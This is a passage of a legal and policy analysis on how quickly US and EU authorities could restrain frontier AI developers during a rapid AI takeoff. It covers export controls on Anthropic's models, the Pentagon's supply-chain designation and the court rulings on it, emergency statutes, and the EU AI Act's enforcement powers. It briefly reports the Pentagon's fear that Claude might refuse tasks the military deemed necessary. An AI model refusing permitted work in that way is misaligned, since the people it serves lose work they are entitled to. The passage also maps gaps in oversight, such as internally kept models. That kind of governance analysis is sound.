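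It is harder to say whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model. The regulations cover goods and technology that leave the United States. They also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a model's weights to a foreign engineer in California, it would probably be releasing technology. But an ordinary user sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, without ever seeing the weights.

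The Harvard essay argues that this isn't a release. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Commerce could reply that a model is different because users can copy some of its abilities. In a technique called distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay argues that recovering source code from object code is a similar, laborious extraction, and that the regulations don't treat that possibility as an export.

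Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might be controlled. This argument would avoid the question of whether a user has access to the model. But it would justify banning only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted the whole model. To defend that broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

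The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against the government, because the bill would be unnecessary if existing law covered remote use. Commerce could have tried to control the weights directly, but it had already abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's category for them. A control on weights alone wouldn't have ended public access to Fable 5, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

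I find the argument against the order stronger, at least as it applied to ordinary users, but both models were offline long before a court could have considered it.

### What made the order fast, and what it left alone

Commerce could act in three days because it relied on an existing statute and had to order only one company to comply. It also skipped interagency review. Anthropic could end everyone's access from one place because the models ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. No company could do this with a model whose weights are already on the internet, because it can't recall the copies.

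The company's cooperation mattered just as much. Anthropic obeyed within hours, even as it publicly disputed the order. Violating export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Bove noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that expected to gain an enormous lead from a few more weeks of work might decide to risk the penalties and refuse, and officials would then have to seek an injunction or seize equipment.

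The order would have done little to slow a takeoff. Lutnick restricted only foreigners' access, so Anthropic could have continued to train new models and let its American staff use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for research. If recursive self-improvement had been under way there, most of it could have continued legally. The main obstacle would have been the loss of access for foreign employees, who make up an important part of the AI workforce. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

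The order bound no other company. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on competitors with comparable cyber capabilities. But it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In principle, Commerce could send the same letter to every frontier developer on the same day, but it would need grounds for each one, and the letters would still govern access rather than training.

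Hoefer warned that each order sets a precedent, and that over time enough of them can work like a general rule that nobody has openly debated.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

Four months earlier the Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic. The company let the military use Claude for most purposes, but its contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

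Anthropic refused. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's response. At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. Some agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

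On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters, each based on a different procurement statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Unlike the June order, these measures bound agencies and contractors, and Anthropic could still develop models and sell them to other customers. Their purpose was also nearly the opposite, since Commerce had restricted a model because its safeguards seemed too weak, while the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to how the military could use its models.

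Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August, the district court in California ruled that the first designation was unlawful. The statute, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. Before the Pentagon can exclude a supplier, it must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief.

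The judge found that the whole justification was a four-page memo, dated three days after the social media posts. Nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors and dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivery. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo had said "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

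The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had also denied the company a hearing beforehand without showing any urgency that would excuse this. The statute did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The ruling came 181 days after the posts.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

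Differences in the wording of the two statutes explain part of the split. The second, section 4713 of title 41, covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority thought this phrase required no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

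The majority also treated the procedural failings as harmless because a fuller process wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which described Anthropic's petition. If other courts adopted that view, officials would have less reason to hear a company before acting against it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026)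 advised contractors that they still have to comply with the second designation until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

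## Executive orders and declared emergencies

When President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, some of them cut off access the same day. A president can give agencies such instructions without a vote or a comment period. An executive order is a formal instruction of this kind, and agencies normally have to follow it as soon as the president signs it. A private company has to obey only if a statute or, rarely, the Constitution gives the president the power to require it.

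### What a signature can change

In one day a president could tell the Commerce Department to start writing a rule, the intelligence agencies to look for signs that AI research has sped up, and every civilian agency to disconnect a dangerous model. Agencies could disconnect the model that afternoon, but the rule would still have to go through the procedures Congress has set.

An order can't supply money either. In June 2026 Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find, but the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

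Government contracts give presidents some indirect influence over companies. If a president makes agencies add a safety term to their contracts, developers that sell to them must accept it or lose the business. Courts limit this influence too. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated, and that December a federal judge blocked the requirement nationwide. A developer close to a decisive lead might also give up its government sales rather than accept the term.

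### Three statutes that add force

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president declares an emergency. The declaration takes effect at once but imposes no duties on anyone by itself. It lets the president use more than a hundred powers in other statutes, but he has to name the ones he will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner with a joint resolution, but the president can veto that, as Trump did in March 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

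Congress wrote nearly all of these powers with other crises in mind, so they fit an AI emergency badly. For example, the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close radio stations in a national emergency, but wire networks only in a war or under the threat of one. It is doubtful whether a data centre counts as a radio station or a wire network.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is much more useful. It lets a president block, prohibit or restrict certain foreign-related transactions (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

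A president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose binding rules on companies within a day. On 21 February 2022, hours after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine, Biden banned Americans from trading with those regions or investing in them. Companies had to stop new business there immediately and got about a month to wind down existing deals. If a foreign group stole the weights of a frontier model, a president could probably freeze the group's assets and forbid American cloud companies to rent it computing power just as quickly.

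The president would have far more trouble using IEEPA against an American company that trains a model in Texas on its own chips, because the company's property has no obvious foreign owner and the danger has no foreign source. Government lawyers could argue that a foreign state was about to steal the model, or point to the company's foreign investors, but a judge might well see either argument as a pretext.

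Congress has also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the exchange of information. In September 2020 a judge relied partly on that exception to block Trump's ban on new downloads of TikTok, hours before it was due to take effect. A chatbot's answers are arguably information too.

A declared emergency doesn't guarantee speed either. In August 2023 Biden used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies, and left the details to the Treasury. The Treasury held two rounds of public comment, and the restrictions began on 2 January 2025, 512 days after Biden signed the order.

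The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute, applies directly to American companies and doesn't require a declared emergency. Its best-known power lets the government make a company fill government orders ahead of everyone else's. On 27 March 2020 Trump told the health department to use this power on General Motors, and by 8 April the department had a contract for 30,000 ventilators. In an AI emergency, officials could use the same power to get chips or computing power for testing a model or defending government networks.

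A president might also try to use the Defense Production Act to stop a training run. The act allows a president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which could perhaps include assigning a company's computing power to other work. But Congress designed the act to promote production. Using it to prevent a company from finishing a dangerous product would require a novel reading of the law, which the company would certainly challenge.

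The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, and those who refuse can face up to a year in prison. President Biden used this power to require AI companies to report information. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years, so they may have lapsed when a president needs them.

### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The deadline was Sunday, 28 January 2024, and the White House announced the next day that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports.

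The reporting duty therefore began around the end of a three-month window. It was also fairly light, because a company could lawfully keep building a dangerous model as long as it told the government.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. If Commerce had completed the rule, the department would have needed a separate procedure to repeal it.

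A president can always undo a predecessor's executive order. This may not matter much during a takeoff that lasts under a year, which would probably fall within a single presidency. It is a bigger problem for preparation, because a reporting system or a team of inspectors that depends on an executive order can disappear years before anyone needs it.

### Order 14409

Trump was due to sign his own main AI order on 21 May 2026, but he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reported calls to the president from David Sacks and technology executives. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

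Accounts differ on how much Trump had weakened the order before signing it. Mitchell wrote that the May version was broader. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the time the government would have to examine a model before wider release had fallen from 90 days to 30, and that an early draft would have made the reviews compulsory. But Pompilio (2026) pointed out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be right if officials made the main cuts before that draft leaked.

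*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 30 days for some tasks and 60 for others. They had 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it.

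A clause in Section 3 of the order states that the section can't be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause applies only to that section, so it didn't limit the government's powers under other statutes. Commerce sent Anthropic its export-control letter ten days after Trump signed the order.

As far as outsiders can tell, agencies met the deadlines only roughly. The Treasury had until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. The White House announced its launch, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the deadline, but the clearinghouse may have existed earlier, since the White House (2026) said in the announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in reports of flaws. Two other 30-day tasks were to "prioritize" the cyber defence of military and national security systems,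 which is too vague to tell whether officials met the deadline.

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had met its deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them.

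More than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to review the framework. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) from the Chinese business news service Yicai, so the text may not have been final. The framework covered only closed models and excluded models whose weights the public can download. The White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

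There is a reasonable case for keeping the NSA's threshold secret, since attackers could learn from a published one which capabilities the government worries about most. But with the threshold secret, the public can't check whether agencies followed the president's instructions, and the order gives nobody the right to sue if they didn't. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

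### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, number 14434, directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents where the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order placed no duties on AI companies.

The same day, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Trump called the standards "morally binding". The agreement appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

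On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. If the count started that day, the deadline is about 1 February 2027. El Cronista found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

Clayton wants companies to report incidents and is considering making this compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, which makes a new statute less likely. If Trump agrees to a reporting duty, the quickest route is probably the information power that Biden used in 2023, because Congress wouldn't have to create a new power.

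Some dates were added to the accord on 3 December, when officials met the companies. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported that the Force had set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The White House presented the deadline as one the companies had agreed to, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

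The companies promised to meet these dates, but missing them would not be illegal. Even if every company keeps to the schedule, the auditors will arrive up to 93 days after the signing, a wait slightly longer than the three-month window.

| Measure | Date | Main deadline | Who has a legal duty | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 30 Oct 2023 | 90 days to require reports | Agencies, and developers through the Defense Production Act | Commerce demanded reports; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
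| Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | 30 and 60 days | Agencies | Clearinghouse launched 12 days late; framework reported complete but unpublished |
| Order 14434 | 29 Sept 2026 | None on safety | Agencies | New terminology |
| White House accord | 29 Sept 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 to hire auditors | Nobody | Deadline still ahead |

### Approval by request

The administration may have more control over releases than its orders suggest. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that a Senate bill to require approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's "current approach". They gave no evidence for this passing remark, but events earlier in the year support part of it.

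That spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, its model with strong cyber capabilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that no law gave officials this authority and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them. In late June the White House made a similar request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Hashim called this a "de facto licensing regime" in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

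Commerce had sent the Fable 5 letter between those two requests, so OpenAI had just seen what might happen to a company that refused. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the result to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance", in which a company can't really say no once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

These cases involved two companies over about two months, and officials were worried mainly about cyberattacks. They are good evidence that the government can hold back a closed model for some weeks when officials are alarmed, but much weaker evidence that every frontier model needs approval. Under the August framework, the government doesn't ask for access to open models.

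Informal requests are fast because a company can agree to one during a phone call. But they are not binding, and those made in 2026, such as the Fable 5 letter, did not restrict a developer's own research. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluated models and complained that companies faced shifting, ad hoc instructions instead of transparent rules.

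### What courts can stop, and when

The main precedent on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, citing no particular statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 on 2 June.

Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

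Suppose a president, without statutory authority, ordered every developer to halt large training runs. Congress hasn't forbidden such an order, but it also hasn't passed proposed bills that would create similar powers. A court would probably treat that as silence, since failing to vote on a bill is different from rejecting it. The president would still need to find the power in the Constitution, and *Youngstown* suggests that even a war might not provide it.

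Losing in court doesn't always stop an order immediately, because judges often suspend a ruling during an appeal.

| Order | Signed | First ruling against it | Effect of that ruling | Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 29 April (day 21) | Suspended the next day | 2 June 1952 (day 55) |
| TikTok download ban | 6 Aug 2020 | 27 Sept (day 52) | Ban never began | None |
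| Worldwide tariffs | 2 April 2025 | 28 May (day 56) | Suspended the next day | 20 Feb 2026 (day 324) |

The tariffs are the clearest modern example of a contested order that lasted. On 2 April 2025, Trump declared an emergency over the trade deficit and used IEEPA to put a 10% tariff on goods from nearly every country. Importers had to start paying three days later. The Court of International Trade ruled against him in May, and the federal appeals court largely agreed in August, calling the tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Invalidates Executive Tariffs Under IEEPA*. But both rulings were on hold while the case continued, so the government kept collecting the tariffs, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026) explains.

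The Supreme Court heard *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 5 November 2025 and decided it on 20 February 2026. It held, by 6 votes to 3, that IEEPA didn't authorise any tariffs. By then, importers had been paying tariffs under the April order for 321 days. They had been paying an earlier set of IEEPA tariffs, on Chinese goods, for 381 days, which is longer than the one-year window.

The decision left the president's power to block foreign transactions intact, so the president could still order a same-day freeze on a foreign AI company's assets. But it made broad readings of old statutes riskier. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the words "regulate" and "importation" couldn't support such a sweeping power, and two other justices joined him in requiring clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic importance. An order that relied on a few general words in the Defense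 Production Act to halt AI training would face the same objection.

An unlawful order might still last long enough to matter. If it stopped dangerous work for ten months, the government would have achieved its aim before losing in court. An AI developer couldn't get those months back, whereas importers can sue for refunds, as Nintendo did two weeks after the tariff decision.

But a president couldn't count on having ten months. The judge in the TikTok case blocked the ban before it had any effect, and one judge could do the same to an AI order within days. In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for people who haven't sued, but that would help the government very little here, because the few frontier developers can all afford to sue.

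## Laws that apply in stages: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Legislatures usually give companies time to prepare for new regulations, whereas federal agencies can carry out a president's order the same day. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its last major duties begin in August 2028. In a takeoff of a year or less, a law like this helps mainly through the duties and powers already in force when the takeoff starts.

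### Why legislators delay duties

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk", a category for AI that companies use in sensitive decisions or build into regulated products as a safety component. A company selling such software has to show that it is accurate enough and was trained on suitable data, but the Act describes these requirements only in general terms. European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical tests, and a company that follows those standards is legally presumed to comply. Some systems also need a check by an outside body that a national authority has approved. Each member state also has to appoint and staff a supervisor.

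If the duty began before any of this existed, the company would have to guess what "accurate enough" meant, and no official could tell it whether it was right. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also argues that a gradual start lets it learn from the first rules before the later ones apply.

The Act's bans took effect first because bans need much less preparation. A company can stop selling a product without waiting for a technical standard.

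### The timetable of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, took about three years to adopt it. The dates below come from *Article 113* as amended in 2026. The count starts at the proposal because it is the closest thing in the EU procedure to a decision to act, although officials had already worked on the text for some time.

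| Step | Date | Days from proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 Aug 2024 | 1,198 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 Feb 2025 | 1,383 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | 1,564 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 Aug 2026 | 1,929 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 Dec 2027 (originally 2 Aug 2026) | 2,416 (originally 1,929) |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 Aug 2028 (originally 2 Aug 2027) | 2,660 (originally 2,294) |

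Even the bans took almost four years to apply. The duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, have a shorter history than the table suggests because they were not in the 2021 proposal. Parliament added rules for "foundation models" to its version of the bill on 14 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The duties began to apply 780 days after that vote, which is still more than twice the longest takeoff window.

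For another year after that, developers had to comply with them, but the European Commission says its enforcement powers didn't yet apply, so it couldn't penalise a company that ignored them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. That exception matters less as developers replace their older models.

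### How the EU postponed the high-risk duties

By late 2025 the standards were badly behind schedule and many national supervisors weren't ready. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), an "omnibus" being a law that amends several others at once, proposed delaying the high-risk duties. They would start some months after the standards and guidance became available, and no later than a set date. Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May.

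The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. With the usual 20-day wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August, 11 days after the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Citing urgency, the legislators instead had the postponement take effect on the third day after publication, 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

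The process took 250 days, about a fifth of the time the AI Act took to enter into force. A contested EU law can evidently pass through the ordinary procedure within a year when a deadline is close and large majorities want it. But the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time, which is easier to agree on quickly than imposing new burdens.

The official reasons for the delay are cost and doubts about whether the rules would work. According to the regulation's preamble, compliance became more expensive than expected because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. A company that built its own tests in 2026 might have had to rebuild them when the official standard appeared. Small firms would probably have suffered most, since they can't afford lawyers to interpret vague requirements.

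Critics of the wider package of digital reforms, including the campaign group European Digital Rights, saw it as a retreat from protections the EU had already promised. Job and loan applicants will go without the Act's safeguards for high-risk AI systems for another 16 months. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time and gives the industry less reason to hurry next time. Industry experts help write the standards, so slow work on a standard can now help postpone the duty that depends on it.

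The delay has a larger effect than the dates suggest, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The maker of a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the start. The main exception is for systems that public authorities will use, which have to comply by August 2030.

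I think the delay was defensible for the duties that depend on standards, but the exemption for existing designs should have kept its original cut-off date. None of this affects frontier models much, because the Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after its AI tool Grok produced manipulated sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators amended the Omnibus to ban AI systems that create such images without consent, or that create child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than 11 months after the investigation began. Legislators could act that quickly partly because the Omnibus was already going through Parliament, much as a US bill can be attached to the annual defence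 bill.

### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act puts the strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. These developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control over the model.

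The European Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Commission has to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could ask for an answer within days.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission test a company's model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. It must consult a board of member-state representatives before starting an evaluation. It can evaluate a model when the company's answers to its questions are insufficient. It can also do so without questioning the company first to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

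The strongest powers are in *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These last measures don't require an evaluation, though the Commission would need good evidence to defend them in court. It can start a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but doesn't have to. If the developer offers suitable commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

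The developer has a right to reply before any such measure is taken. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) borrows its procedural safeguards from an EU regulation on product safety checks, which normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond. That is 14 calendar days, the whole two-week window. If the measure is too urgent to wait, officials may act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. If the company sues, the measure stays in force unless a court suspends it.

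| Power | Waiting time in the law | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | None; the Commission sets the deadline | First requests in late August |
| Evaluation | None fixed; consultation of the board | None announced |
| Risk reduction | An evaluation, then normally 10 working days | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Normally 10 working days; none if urgent | None announced |
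| Fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | None announced |

So far the Commission has used only the first power, to request information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

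If Mätzler's date is right, the requests went out 34 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. For the first 12 of those days, the Commission had no enforcement powers over such models. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, officials were still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

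Seven weeks is a reasonable pace for a first inquiry into many companies, but it would take more than half of a three-month takeoff. Technical capacity may limit the Commission more than procedure does. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test the most advanced models. Until those are ready, officials must rely more on what developers and outside experts tell them.

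The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems that run on their maker's own model, such as chatbots. The office's staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, seal its records and order it to provide access. The office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses.

These powers have two gaps that matter in a takeoff. They mainly cover models that a company puts on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. A developer that kept its best model for its own AI research might therefore have very few obligations to the EU. Arab48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That is a fair description for a model the company intends to sell, since developers must notify the Commission once they know that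 a model will pass the threshold, but it is doubtful for a model that the company only ever uses internally.

The other gap is geographical, because the Commission can take an American model off the European market while its developer goes on using and selling it elsewhere. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion, which it might be willing to pay for a decisive lead.

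Still, the Commission has a much clearer legal basis for ordering a model's withdrawal than the US Commerce Department had for its letter to Anthropic. If both decided on the same day that a released model was dangerous, the Commission could probably act almost as fast as the Commerce Department and would have a better chance of winning in court.

### Faster European instruments

If the existing powers didn't fit the danger, the EU would need a new law. Normally only the Commission can propose one, so the European Parliament can't introduce one itself, as a member of Congress can. National parliaments then have eight weeks to examine the proposal before the Council adopts a position, but the EU treaties allow an exception for urgent cases.

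Parliament has an urgent procedure that lets it vote without a committee report. It used this procedure on 26 March 2020 for a law that let airlines keep their airport slots while flights were grounded. The law took effect 19 days after the Commission proposed it. Parliament also used the procedure for the EU's COVID-19 travel certificate in 2021. The certificate took 106 days because Parliament and the Council, which must approve identical text, disagreed about its terms.

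Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the ministers in the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" without Parliament's approval, in particular when supplies of some product run short. They decide by qualified majority, which requires 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population, so one government can't veto a measure.

Ministers relied on Article 122 after Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022. The Commission proposed a gas-saving regulation on 20 July, the Council adopted it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 9 August. It set a voluntary target for member states to cut their gas use by 15%, which would become binding if the Council declared an alert, so it did not immediately require companies to use less. A second regulation that autumn did bind companies, by capping the revenue that many electricity producers could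 keep.

| Measure | Route | Proposal | First main effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport slots | Urgent vote in Parliament | 13 March 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 19 |
| COVID-19 certificate | Urgent vote in Parliament | 17 March 2021 | 1 July 2021 | 106 |
| Gas saving | Article 122 | 20 July 2022 | 9 Aug 2022 | 20 |
| Electricity revenue cap | Article 122 | 14 Sept 2022 | 1 Dec 2022 | 78 |

Three of the four fit in a three-month window, but it is uncertain whether the Council could use Article 122 against a dangerous AI model. If AI-driven cyberattacks were closing banks or power stations, ministers could plausibly treat the matter as economic. That would be harder to argue from a forecast that AI research was about to accelerate. The Council stretched the article in December 2025, when it used it to stop frozen Russian central bank assets from returning to Russia, nine days after the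 Commission proposed the measure.

In August 2025 Parliament sued the Council for bypassing it in this way when ministers adopted a €150 billion programme of defence loans under the same article. An EU court could annul an AI measure on the same grounds, but the measure would normally bind companies until the court ruled.

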